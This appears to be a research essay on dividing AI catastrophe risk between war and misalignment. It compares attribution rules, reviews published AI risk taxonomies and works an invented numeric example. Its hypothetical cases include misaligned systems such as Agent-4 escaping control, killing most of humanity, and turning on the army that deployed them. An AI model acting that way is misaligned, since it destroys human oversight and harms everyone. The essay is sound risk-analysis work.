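The removal rule, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, assigns a catastrophe to every source without which it would not have happened. Case A counts as misalignment because a system with the right aims would not have killed most of humanity. It also counts as war if the committee would have shelved Agent-4 without a rival two months behind. The vote was 6–4, so only two members would have had to change sides.

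This rule is the most useful to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because it measures how much safer the world would be without a given source. But the analyst has to specify what that imaginary world looks like. In case B, "no war" could mean a secure peace in which the army finishes its tests, or a tense peace in which it hurries anyway. "No misalignment" is just as vague, since it could mean that the army had an obedient command system or none at all. With an obedient system, the generals might have fought a far more destructive war.

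Estimates of deaths from the war in the Congo show how much can depend on the comparison. The International Rescue Committee's *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the war, so the estimate needs a peacetime death rate. The committee used 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report, produced by a Canadian research group, argued for 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000. If the wartime rate had been 2.5, to take an invented figure, the lower peacetime rate would give twice as many excess deaths as the higher one.

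Neither baseline is obviously correct. Congo Research Group (2010) tends to side with the aid organisation, noting that the organisation had rejected two lower figures, 1.3 from the government's 1984 census and 1.2 from UNICEF for 1996, to avoid exaggerating the toll. The rate of 2.0 comes from a year when the war had already begun, so it may include some of the war's effects. The two sides also disagreed about the wartime figures. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), the Canadian group objected that the first two of the five surveys did not use representative samples.

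Even a careful comparison with pre-war data can leave a lot of uncertainty. *Civil war and death in Yemen* uses 91 household surveys from 2012 to 2019 to estimate 168,212 excess deaths in Yemen between 2015 and 2019. The estimated death rates before and during the conflict were so close that their margins of error overlapped. A small mistake in the baseline would therefore greatly change the total.

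The analyst also has to decide how long after a war to keep counting its effects. Of the 5.4 million deaths the International Rescue Committee estimated, about 2.1 million came after the war formally ended in 2002. In case B, the army might keep its command system after a ceasefire and lose control of it five years later. Under the removal rule, that peacetime catastrophe would still count toward war's share if the army would never have fielded the system without the war.

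The opposite mistake is to attribute everything that happens during a war to the war. Spagat and Pedersen report 16,300 non-violent deaths in Gaza over their survey period, but pre-war trends would account for almost half of them. Similarly, a misaligned system that fails during a war might have failed without one.

### When either cause would have been enough

The removal rule fails in cases of overdetermination, where each of two causes would have produced the result by itself. Suppose two countries at war launch enough nuclear weapons to end civilisation. On the same day, for unrelated reasons, a misaligned system releases a pathogen that would also have ended it. If either the war or the misaligned system had been absent, the other would still have ended civilisation, so the rule assigns the catastrophe to neither source.

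In cases A and B, both sources are necessary, so the rule assigns the whole case to each and the shares can add up to more than 100%. With enough overdetermined cases, the total can fall below 100%. These two errors may cancel out, so an analyst can't tell from the total alone which kind of case dominates.

A coincidence of missiles and pathogens is far-fetched, but overdetermination can easily arise earlier in the chain. Suppose a company skips a safety test because the army wants its model within 30 days and because a competitor is about to release a similar one, and either pressure would have been enough. Under the removal rule, neither pressure is responsible for the skipped test, because the company would have skipped it even if that pressure had been absent.

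A backup cause creates a similar problem. If the committee in *AI 2027* had shut Agent-4 down, its Chinese rival might have built an equally dangerous system a few months later. In that case, the shutdown would have changed when the catastrophe happened and which company was responsible. Agent-4 would still explain why this particular catastrophe happened, but removing it would not change a forecast of whether any such catastrophe will happen by 2100.

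When two causes tie, WHO has the coder pick the one that the doctor wrote first. In its example, a patient dies of sepsis after an infection of the abdominal lining, and the doctor lists a blocked intestinal artery and a ruptured appendix, each of which is an obvious cause of that infection. This rule always produces an answer, but the answer would change if the doctor had listed the two conditions in the other order.

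For AI risk, the better question is whether the catastrophe would still occur if both sources disappeared together. If it would not, the analyst can assign it to the pair. The analyst then needs to note that either source alone would have been sufficient, because the practical advice differs from cases where both were necessary. In case A, a government could prevent the catastrophe by ending the race or by fixing the system. In the example of the missiles and the pathogen, it would have to address both sources.

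### Count under both

This rule counts a case under every source that contributed to it, even if the catastrophe would have happened without that source. Cases A, B and C each count once as war and once as misalignment. The example of the missiles and the pathogen does too, so the rule can handle overdetermined cases.

WHO uses this method as well as selecting a single underlying cause. Part 1 of the international death certificate gives the chain of events leading to death, and Part 2 gives other significant conditions that contributed. Coders assign a code to every condition before they choose the underlying cause, and WHO wants statistical offices to keep both the full set of codes and the underlying cause. According to *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate*, statistics based only on the underlying cause ignore nearly 70% of the conditions on American certificates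 and nearly 74% of those on Czech ones. Deaths with very different histories can then look as though the same disease caused them.

Percentages from this method don't add up to 100%. *Linking death registration and survey data* examines the records of 779 people who died after taking part in a long-running Irish study of ageing. If we count every condition on the death certificate, tumours played a part in 40.8% of the deaths, circulatory diseases in 52.6% and respiratory diseases in 34.4%. These three groups alone add up to 127.8%. Each percentage correctly measures the share of deaths that involved the disease, but the sum isn't meaningful because some deaths are counted more than once.

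In the same way, a security analyst and a misalignment researcher could both include case A in full. Their figures would show how much risk involved war and how much involved misalignment. A reader would be wrong to add the two figures or to assume that any risk not attributed to war must come from misalignment.

The rule also needs a threshold for what counts as a contribution. Some of the Irish records listed up to seven contributory causes. For case A, an analyst could list the race, the system's aims, the superficial fixes and the membership of the committee. If each gets full credit, a minor influence looks as important as a major one. *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* explores weighting the causes of each death instead, and the equal-split share applies the same idea to AI risk.

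Accident investigators often list contributing factors without dividing blame between them, and leave legal liability to the courts. In the 2018 Uber crash, the disabled brake, the fear of looking bad beside competitors and the pressure from above each suggest a different repair: restoring the brake, changing what the company rewards, and protecting safety decisions from deadlines. Assigning 40% of the crash to the brake and 60% to the pressure would not improve any of these repairs, and it would give everyone involved a reason to argue about the percentages and perhaps to tell investigators less.

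An investigator of case B could similarly list the cancelled tests, the order to cancel them, the fault in the system and the lack of a way to shut it down. This list would help an army prevent a repetition, but it would not show a government with a limited budget whether to spend the next million on diplomacy or alignment research.

### A joint category

The remaining option is to create a separate class for catastrophes that needed both sources. Cases A, B and C go into it, and the war and misalignment headings keep only the cases that needed one source. This counts each case once, so the shares add up to 100%, and it avoids assigning a mixed case to a single cause.

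WHO sometimes does the same thing with diseases. If hardening of the arteries throughout the body leads to heart disease, the coder replaces both with a single code for atherosclerotic heart disease, which keeps information that choosing one of them would lose.

An analyst who uses a joint category for AI risk should also record the order of events. In cases A and B, rivalry leads people to deploy or keep a misaligned system. In case C, a misaligned system leads people into a war. With the order recorded, the analyst can later convert the figures to the last-link or first-link rule, but no one can recover the mixed cases from last-link figures alone.

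The disadvantage of a joint category is that it doesn't produce a single ranking. If war alone accounts for 3 percentage points of risk, misalignment alone for 4 and the joint category for 3, a reader can make either source larger by assigning the joint cases to it, and some will do so without mentioning it.

The number of classes also grows quickly. *n* sources have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so two sources produce 3 classes and four produce 15. Few forecasters could give meaningful probabilities for all 15. An analyst with many sources may have to keep separate classes for the most important combinations and group the rest.

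### The influenza of 1918

War probably helped to spread the 1918 influenza pandemic, a disaster that weapons didn't cause. Gill and Oxford (2026), in *The ‘Spanish’ influenza pandemic*, put the death toll at well over 50 million. *Combating an invisible enemy* states that influenza killed more Americans than the war did. That comparison follows the last-link rule, because it only makes sense if influenza deaths don't count as war deaths.

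Even the last link is uncertain here. Gill and Oxford attribute many of the deaths to bacteria that invaded the lungs after influenza had weakened the body's defences. Applied strictly, the rule would assign those deaths to the bacteria. Most people instead name the virus, one step earlier, because it explains why so many died at once. An analyst of case A makes a similar choice by treating the misaligned system as the last link instead of the biological weapons it released.

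The first link is harder still. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* connects the origin of the pandemic to the millions of men in military camps and trenches. One suggested starting point is the British base at Étaples in northern France, where soldiers lived close together near pigs, ducks and geese. In early 1917, army doctors there found an unusual, pus-producing bronchitis in 45.5% of 156 consecutive post-mortems. Gill and Oxford think this was an early form of the pandemic. But *A year of terror and a century of reflection* describes the origin of the virus as still unknown.

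Gill and Oxford also suggest how the virus could have crossed the Atlantic. American medical volunteers at Étaples, known as the Harvard Unit, were free to leave after six months, and some sailed for New York during the outbreak. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, it built 32 camps with shelter for almost two million people. Gill and Oxford propose that the virus mutated in these crowded camps into a form that killed a smaller proportion of its victims but spread much more easily. In 1918, more than 100,000 men a month sailed for Europe. Gill and Oxford concede that nobody will ever know whether the volunteers carried the virus. Testing their hypothesis would require lung tissue preserved from the time.

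If the hypothesis is right, the pandemic might never have happened without the war, and the removal rule would assign nearly all of the deaths to the war. But *A year of terror and a century of reflection* notes that earlier pandemics spread largely along trade routes. A virus that already spread easily could therefore have gone round the world in peacetime, perhaps more slowly. The war would then account only for the additional deaths caused by faster spread and worse conditions. A century of research has not settled which account is closer to the truth, and analysts of a hypothetical AI catastrophe should expect at least as much uncertainty.

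Counting the deaths under both war and disease would be accurate, and so would a joint category for epidemics that war spreads. The parallel with AI is limited, though, because people in cases A and B choose to deploy a system they could have tested further, while no general decided to use the influenza virus.

### Which rule suits which purpose

Forecasters need categories that don't overlap and that someone could apply after the event. A joint category prevents overlap, but it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether military urgency made the difference. A forecasting tournament that needs a clear result could use a last-link question, such as whether a misaligned system will kill 100 million people before 2100. A separate question could cover how likely it is that such a system would have entered service early because of war or military competition.

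The removal rule is a reasonable start for assigning responsibility. In case A, it identifies the developers who built a misaligned system and, if the race made the difference, the governments that sustained the race. It should not be the only test, because it would excuse people whose rivals were about to do the same thing. Counting every significant contributor avoids this. Blame also depends on what people knew and what choices they had. The committee in *AI 2027* had heard the warnings about Agent-4, while the soldiers who operate the command system in case B may not know that anyone cancelled its tests.

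A government or funder setting priorities also needs the removal rule, but with a realistic alternative instead of a perfect one. No treaty will abolish rivalry between states, so the useful comparison is between the likely future with and without a particular treaty. Benefits calculated this way can't simply be added up. In case A, a treaty and a better alignment method might each be enough to prevent the catastrophe, so adding their benefits would count the same prevented catastrophe twice.

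## Check where existing AI risk taxonomies put the case

Analysts often use a published list of AI risks instead of choosing their own sorting rule, so the list they pick determines where mixed cases go. Before using a list, an analyst should check what it sorts by, where cases A and B fall in it, and whether one case can appear under two headings.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT's review and database of published taxonomies, reports that many are designed more to be comprehensive than to keep categories separate, so a single risk can fall under several. Others are shorter and tidier but leave risks out.

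### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. An accident meant harm from "AI systems behaving in unintended ways". Nobody intended what the systems in cases A and B did, so both count as accidents.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a category called structure. It covers AI's effect on the situation, as in their submarine example, and also the way existing competition and incentives cause risks from AI, including risks that at first look like plain accidents. Cases A and B fit this second part well, so each is an accident with a structural cause.

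The article also contains a rough test for how much structure matters. People who think in terms of accidents or misuse look for one person whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm, while people who think structurally assume that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, the structural thinkers ask why the slope was so steep instead of what set it off. In case A, the committee's narrow vote suggests that individual decisions mattered, but if the Chinese rival would soon have caused the same disaster, structure was the main problem.

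For case B, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. He expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their "machine speed" put American forces at a disadvantage. An official in that position may fully understand the risk of accidents and still accept it.

Since a case can be both an accident and structural, the three headings can't divide up a total. Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective an analyst can take on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They suggest asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it. The second question is close to the removal rule. An analyst could still define a structural category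 as the risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

Case A also falls in a gap between accident and misuse. Its committee didn't want a catastrophe, but it had heard the warnings, so "accident" sounds too innocent for its decision. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter takes the post to mean that negligent but unintended events might make up most of the risk. Rohin Shah replies there that calling a product failure an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault.

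A commenter on Whittlestone's post proposes a finer scale, borrowed from law, that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. The committee in case A was probably reckless, because it knew there was some chance of harm. The officer who cancelled the tests in case B might have been reckless or only negligent, depending on what he knew about them. The scale is a better way to discuss blame, but it grades people's decisions, and one catastrophe can involve several people whose decisions get different grades.

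### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk, each with a different kind of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). The AI race category covers "competitive pressures that could drive us to deploy AIs in unsafe ways". The rogue AI category covers "the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than we are".

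Case A belongs under both of these headings, because competition helped keep Agent-4 running and Agent-4's successors escaped human control. It also arguably fits the organizational heading, which includes failing to invest in safety research and suppressing internal concerns. OpenBrain's leaders heard their safety team's concerns but overrode them and settled for quick fixes. Case B fits the same three headings, since an army in a military race cuts its testing short and then loses control of the system.

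An example in the paper shows the overlap. Military leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI systems, but that holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders could accept the 10% risk. This example is very close to case B. It appears in the chapter on the AI race, although an uncontrolled AI would do the damage.

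The same chapter has a story about automated warfare. Armed forces on all sides hand retaliation over to AI because they fear a surprise attack and don't trust their rivals to hold back. A system malfunctions, falsely detects an attack and strikes back. The other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. This resembles case C, with a malfunction in place of misalignment. The deaths come from a war, but the list has no heading for war, so the story goes under the race.

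The race heading therefore covers both a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely and the wars that have no other place on the list. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call all four sources "proximate causes", a term that suits rogue AI much better than a race. They don't claim that the headings exclude one another, though. Their paper has a section on connections between the risks, and they describe autonomous weapons as a possible "on-ramp" to malicious use, accidents, loss of control and war.

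### A decision tree based on accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, offer what they call an exhaustive taxonomy of societal-scale harm from AI. They sort by accountability, which means whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The analyst works through up to five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
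2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

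Engineers use a similar method, fault tree analysis, to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. Because each question has only two answers, every harm gets a type, and it gets only one if everyone agrees on the answers.

People are unlikely to agree on how to classify case A. The first two questions look easy to answer, because OpenBrain is a unified company and expected an enormous impact. The answer to the third depends on whose expectations count. The safety team expected a serious risk, while the committee heard that the evidence was inconclusive. Case A is type 3 if we rely on the committee's hopes and type 4 if we rely on the safety team's warnings.

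The first answer becomes doubtful later in the story. Two misaligned AIs working for rival governments jointly design Consensus-1, the system that does the killing. An analyst who starts from Consensus-1 may find no unified group accountable for it, which would make case A type 1. Type 1 is also where Critch and Russell discuss competition. In one of their stories, companies hand more and more control to AI to keep up with one another, until automated firms no longer need people.

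Case B falls under a different type. If the command system is a weapon, the case is type 6, because the system's creators intended it to harm the enemy and were acting for a state. Case D, in which the weapons obey their operators, is also type 6. Case B is type 6 even though the system turned on its own army, because the fourth question is about what the creators intended, not whom the system harmed. If the army had instead adopted a civilian model whose developer meant no harm, the case would be type 3 or 4.

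None of the six types corresponds to misalignment, because Critch and Russell thought research on large-scale risks had focused too much on a single misaligned system. They wanted to include harm from interacting systems and from deliberate use. Risk can be divided among their types in shares that add up to 100%, but those shares would describe accountability. The total for type 6 wouldn't show how much of that risk would remain if every weapon followed its instructions.

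### War as misuse

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, covers existential risks that come from human decisions about very powerful AI. It counts an extinction-level war fought with aligned AI as misuse. It sets aside catastrophes in which AI works in ways that "clearly and directly go against the decisions of its operators", and treats takeover by a misaligned system as an accident risk.

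Case D therefore goes under Martin's heading for war, while cases A and B fall outside the survey. The boundary is less clear for systems that are merely unreliable. In one scenario, companies rush out faulty models and people use them for important decisions anyway. Martin counts this as misuse because existing training methods and proper testing would be enough to prevent it, but concedes that it could lead to a full AI takeover. In case B, the army also skipped its tests. If those tests would easily have caught the fault, the case is partly misuse by Martin's reasoning, even though it is an accident because the system rebelled against its operators.

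This scheme defines war broadly. In another scenario, a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm, NATO strikes first, and the war goes nuclear. Martin puts this under war, although a faulty system started it. A case C in which the misaligned system aimed to cause the war would be harder to place, because the survey first separates out takeovers by hostile AI.

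Martin concludes that war scenarios pose the biggest threat overall, but the comparison is only with other kinds of misuse and social breakdown, so it doesn't show that war is a larger danger than misalignment. A complete total would have to take cases A and B from an estimate of misalignment risk, after a check that the estimate includes systems deployed in wartime. If the estimate excludes those systems on the assumption that war research covers them, the total will omit both cases.

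### AI as the background condition

In cases A and B, war or rivalry is the background condition and AI does the damage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) mostly covers the reverse. It argues that existing kinds of AI can raise the chance of catastrophes from other sources, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For example, AI could worsen tensions between nuclear powers or spread misinformation that weakens the response to a pandemic.

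They draw this as a diagram, with effects of AI, such as changes in relations between states, on one side and six kinds of existential risk on the other. The six are natural, nuclear, biological and environmental risks, unaligned AGI, and a stable repressive regime. Arrows between the two sides show the causal routes.

One route closely matches case A. AI raises tension between states, the tension becomes an arms race, and developers cut corners on safety until they deploy an unaligned AGI. AI is both the initial influence on politics and the direct cause of the disaster.

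Case B has no route because the arrows from great-power war lead only to nuclear and biological risk. An analyst would have to fit a rushed wartime deployment under the arms race or draw a new arrow from war to unaligned AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would probably not object to the new arrow, since they mention that a great-power war could increase funding for new and more dangerous weapons.

The diagram handles mixed cases better than most lists because it keeps conditions separate from catastrophes. Case A falls under unaligned AGI, and the arms race is an arrow leading to that risk. Still, the six risks can overlap. Consensus-1 kills most of its victims with biological weapons, so someone could put case A under biological risk instead.

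The arrows also can't be read as shares of risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that an effect of AI with more arrows, or with arrows to more risks, might matter more, but they call any such conclusion highly uncertain. Even if someone later put probabilities on the arrows, adding those to the totals for the six risks would count the same risk twice.

### Databases and official lists

*The AI risk repository* includes a causal taxonomy that sorts risks by entity (whether a human or an AI caused the risk), intent (whether they did so intentionally) and timing (whether it happened before or after deployment). Someone who classifies case A by the release of the biological weapons will record an AI that acted intentionally after deployment, while someone who classifies it by the committee's vote will record humans who didn't intend the harm.

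The taxonomy describes how existing publications attribute risks, so a risk's code depends partly on who described it, even though the categories within each field look exclusive. A misalignment researcher and a security analyst could each publish an account of case B, and these could become separate entries with different codes. Counting entries would then measure what people have written about rather than how likely the risks are.

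The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, so both cases go there, whatever part a war or a race played.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four main systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. War and competition are not on the list. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act therefore doesn't cover a command system that an army uses only for fighting, even if the system fails through the loss of control that the code describes. Anyone who built a picture of AI risk from companies' reports under the Act would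 probably miss case B.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The last step in the chain, and the incentives behind it | Accident with a structural cause | Accident with a structural cause |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of risk | AI race, rogue AI and organizational risk | AI race, rogue AI and organizational risk |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability of the AI's creators | Type 3 or 4, possibly type 1 | Type 6 if built as a weapon, otherwise type 3 or 4 |
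| Martin | Human decisions, then outcome | Excluded as an accident | Excluded as an accident, but close to misuse if ordinary tests would have caught the fault |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Causal route from AI to existential risk | Unaligned AGI, by way of an arms race | No exact route |
| *The AI risk repository* | Entity, intent and timing | AI or human, depending on the description | AI or human, depending on the description |
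| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | Loss of control | Outside the AI Act if the use is exclusively military |

### Lists for prevention and lists for adding up

The most common fault in these lists, for the purpose of dividing risk into shares, is that they put direct causes alongside background conditions such as an AI race. Every catastrophe a race leads to also has a direct cause, such as a misaligned system, an accident, a deliberate attack or a war. If that cause has its own heading, the catastrophe belongs under two headings.

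Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster assigns 4 percentage points of risk to rogue AI and 3 to the AI race, and that 2 points of each estimate cover the same catastrophes, in which a race led someone to deploy a rogue system. Both estimates may be correct, but adding them gives 7 points when the real total is 5, because the 2 shared points are counted twice.

Deleting the race heading would remove some double counting, but it would also leave out automated wars that start by mistake, because the list by Hendrycks and colleagues has no other place for them.

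The obvious reply is that these lists were written to help prevent catastrophes, and their headings were never meant to be added up. A fire inspector's checklist can include both faulty wiring and broken smoke alarms, although the same death may involve both. Leaving either out to avoid overlap would make the checklist worse, since an electrician can fix the wiring and the landlord can fix the alarms.

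Several of the writers describe their aims in much this way. Hendrycks and colleagues present their four headings as sources of risk "that warrant intervention". They recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI for the AI race, and technical research for rogue AI. Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but useless. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to look beyond the last step in the causal chain because there are more opportunities to intervene earlier.

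This is a good defence of the lists, but it doesn't cover every use their writers make of them. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". That claim ranks a background condition above direct causes. It could be true under the first-link or removal rule, since a race may lead to most of the catastrophes that rogue AI carries out. The last-link rule would attribute those catastrophes to rogue AI. A reader who doesn't know which rule applies can't tell whether the claim conflicts with the view that misalignment is the main danger.

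An analyst can turn a list of risks made for prevention into one whose shares add up by recording direct causes and conditions separately. The four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues would become a list of direct causes (malicious use, rogue AI, accidents and war) and a list of conditions (including races and weak safety practices). Each catastrophe gets exactly one direct cause and as many conditions as apply. Case A is then rogue AI, with a race and weak safety practices as conditions. Case B is the same but with war as a third condition, so war has to be on both lists. Only the direct causes add up to 100%. An analyst who wants to apply a different rule can use the conditions to find which cases to move.

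## Calculate the shares under each rule

After recording the direct cause and the conditions for each catastrophe, an analyst can calculate war's share under any of the rules. The example in this section applies all the rules to the same facts, using invented numbers.

### An invented example with 1,000 histories

This example assumes 1,000 equally likely histories of the period between now and 2040. In 700 of them there is no military urgency, and misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in 35 (5%). The other 300 contain a war or a military race. Governments shorten their tests in these histories, and misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in 45 (15%). Another 20 of the 300 end like case D, with people deliberately using AI weapons that work as intended.

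| Histories | Number | Misalignment catastrophe | Deliberate use of AI weapons | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without military urgency | 700 | 35 | 0 | 665 |
| With military urgency | 300 | 45 | 20 | 235 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 900 |

Catastrophe occurs in 100 of the 1,000 histories, so the total risk is 10%. Because there are 100 catastrophes, each count of catastrophes is also a percentage of the total risk. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits Case C, in which a misaligned system provokes a war.

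Some of the rules also depend on how many of the 45 catastrophes would have happened without the urgency, which nobody could observe. If the 300 histories would otherwise have been like the other 700, then 5% of them, or 15, would still have ended in a misalignment catastrophe. We can assume for now that those 15 are all among the 45, so the other 30 would not have happened without the urgency.

| Rule | War | Misalignment | Joint | Sum |
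|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | 20 | 80 | – | 100 |
| First link | 65 | 35 | – | 100 |
| Count under both | 65 | 80 | – | 145 |
| Removal | 50 | 80 | – | 130 |
| Joint category | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Equal split | 35 | 65 | – | 100 |

Under the last-link rule, war gets only the 20 catastrophes in which people used the weapons. Under the first-link rule, war also gets the 45 in which urgency came before the misaligned system's attack, for a total of 65, and misalignment keeps the 35 without urgency. If those 45 are counted under both war and misalignment, war still has 65, but misalignment has all 80 in which a misaligned system did the damage.

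Under the removal rule, we take away one source and count the catastrophes that remain. Without war, 50 remain: the original 35 and the 15 that would have happened anyway. Without misalignment, only the 20 deliberate ones remain. War's removal share is therefore 50% and misalignment's is 80%. The joint category contains the 30 catastrophes that needed both war and misalignment.

Two analysts who agree on every fact in this example could therefore report that war is 20% of AI risk or 65% of it.

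The first-link rule gives war a higher figure than the removal rule does because it counts the 15 catastrophes that would have happened anyway. The records for those 15 would look much like those for the other 30, with a rival, a waiver and then a disaster. If investigators ran the skipped tests and found that testing would have made no difference in those 15 cases, a strict first-link analyst would move the cases to misalignment, and each source would have 50.

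### Splitting the joint cases

The joint category leaves 30 catastrophes that are not assigned to any one source. The equal-split share divides them according to how much each source adds to the total, which depends on the order in which the sources are counted.

With neither source present, there are no catastrophes. If we add military urgency first, people deliberately using AI weapons cause a catastrophe in 20 of the 1,000 histories, but every AI system still behaves as intended. Adding misalignment then raises the total to 100, an increase of 80. If we add misalignment first, it causes a catastrophe in 5% of the histories, or 50. Adding urgency then raises the total to 100.

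| Order of arrival | War adds | Misalignment adds |
|---|---|---|
| War, then misalignment | 20 | 80 |
| Misalignment, then war | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 35 | 65 |

The 30 joint catastrophes always go to the source that arrives second, because they can't happen until both are present. Each source arrives second in one of the two orders, so on average it gets 15 of them. War has 20 + 15 = 35, and misalignment has 50 + 15 = 65. (The first-link rule produces the same pair of numbers the other way round, which is a coincidence.)

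The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced this method, usually called the Shapley value, in 1951 to divide winnings among cooperating players. It is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two sources that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. A source that never makes a difference gets nothing. The shares for two separate sets of catastrophes can be added to get the shares for both sets combined. The work grows quickly with the number of sources, since three sources have 6 possible orders and five have 120.

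Any division into shares is a choice, even when it is mathematically tidy. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, discuss people who would not have developed lung cancer without both asbestos and smoking, so each exposure is fully a cause of the disease. They argue that how much of the compensation each responsible party should pay is a legal question, not a scientific one. At the time, courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full, even when the victim smoked.

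The formula also works for the invented example. If a proportion *p* of the joint catastrophes is assigned to war, war's share is 20 + 30*p*. This gives the last-link answer of 20 when *p* = 0, the equal split of 35 when *p* = ½, and 50 when *p* = 1. No fact about the 1,000 histories determines *p*.

Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead divide a total according to one chosen order of the risk factors. If we remove war first in the invented example, war gets the 50 catastrophes this prevents and misalignment gets the remaining 50. If we remove misalignment first, it gets 80 and war gets 20. A single order makes sense when someone will deal with one source before the other. Otherwise, the choice of order determines which source gets the joint cases, and a reader may not notice that a choice was made.

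The equal-split share also doesn't measure what a policy would achieve. Ending the urgency in this example would prevent 50 catastrophes, so a government that expected to prevent only 35 would underestimate the benefit of peace.

### Errors in the total

Suppose a security institute reports a 6.5% risk of an AI catastrophe that involves military urgency, and an alignment group reports an 8% risk of one that involves misalignment. Both figures are correct. A journalist who adds them will report a total risk of 14.5% when the true figure is 10%, because both figures include the 45 mixed histories.

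The error is easier to miss if the journalist reports only shares. Dividing 65 and 80 by 145 gives 45% for war and 55% for misalignment, which look reasonable because they add up to 100%. But none of the rules in the table produces this split, and the calculation still counts the mixed histories twice.

With omission, the security institute counts only the 20 deliberate attacks because it expects alignment researchers to cover faulty systems. The alignment group counts only the 35 peacetime failures because it expects security researchers to cover wars. The sum is 5.5%, too low by the same 4.5 percentage points. The shares are 36% for war and 64% for misalignment, almost identical to the equal split, so checking only the shares would not reveal that the estimate omits nearly half the risk.

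### Why removal shares can add up to more than 100%

The removal shares in the example correctly add up to 130%. Epidemiologists have long found that the shares for causes of a disease can also total more than 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains this with a model of component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, flipping a switch turns on a light only if the power, wiring and bulb are all working, but people call the switch the cause because it is usually the last part to change.

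A sufficient cause produces the disease only if all its components are present. In case B, the system's aims, its access to weapons and the cancelled tests could all be components of one sufficient cause, and the removal rule gives each full credit.

Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show the effect on percentages. Per 100,000 people followed for a year, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the last group had not smoked, its rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If it had not drunk alcohol, its rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because both include the cases that required both habits.

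Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, illustrate the overlap with a hypothetical group of 1,000 smokers who also work with asbestos, 35 of whom get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, 9 got it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the manuscript misprints this as 61%). The two percentages add to 157%, although removing both would prevent only 34 of the 35 cases.

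The general formula for a removal share is

removal share of a source = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*

where *R* is the total risk and *R*₀ is the risk that would remain without the source. For military urgency, this is (10% − 5%) / 10% = 50%. For misalignment, it is (10% − 2%) / 10% = 80%. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease the population attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it in this way, with the risk among people who lack the exposure as *R*₀.

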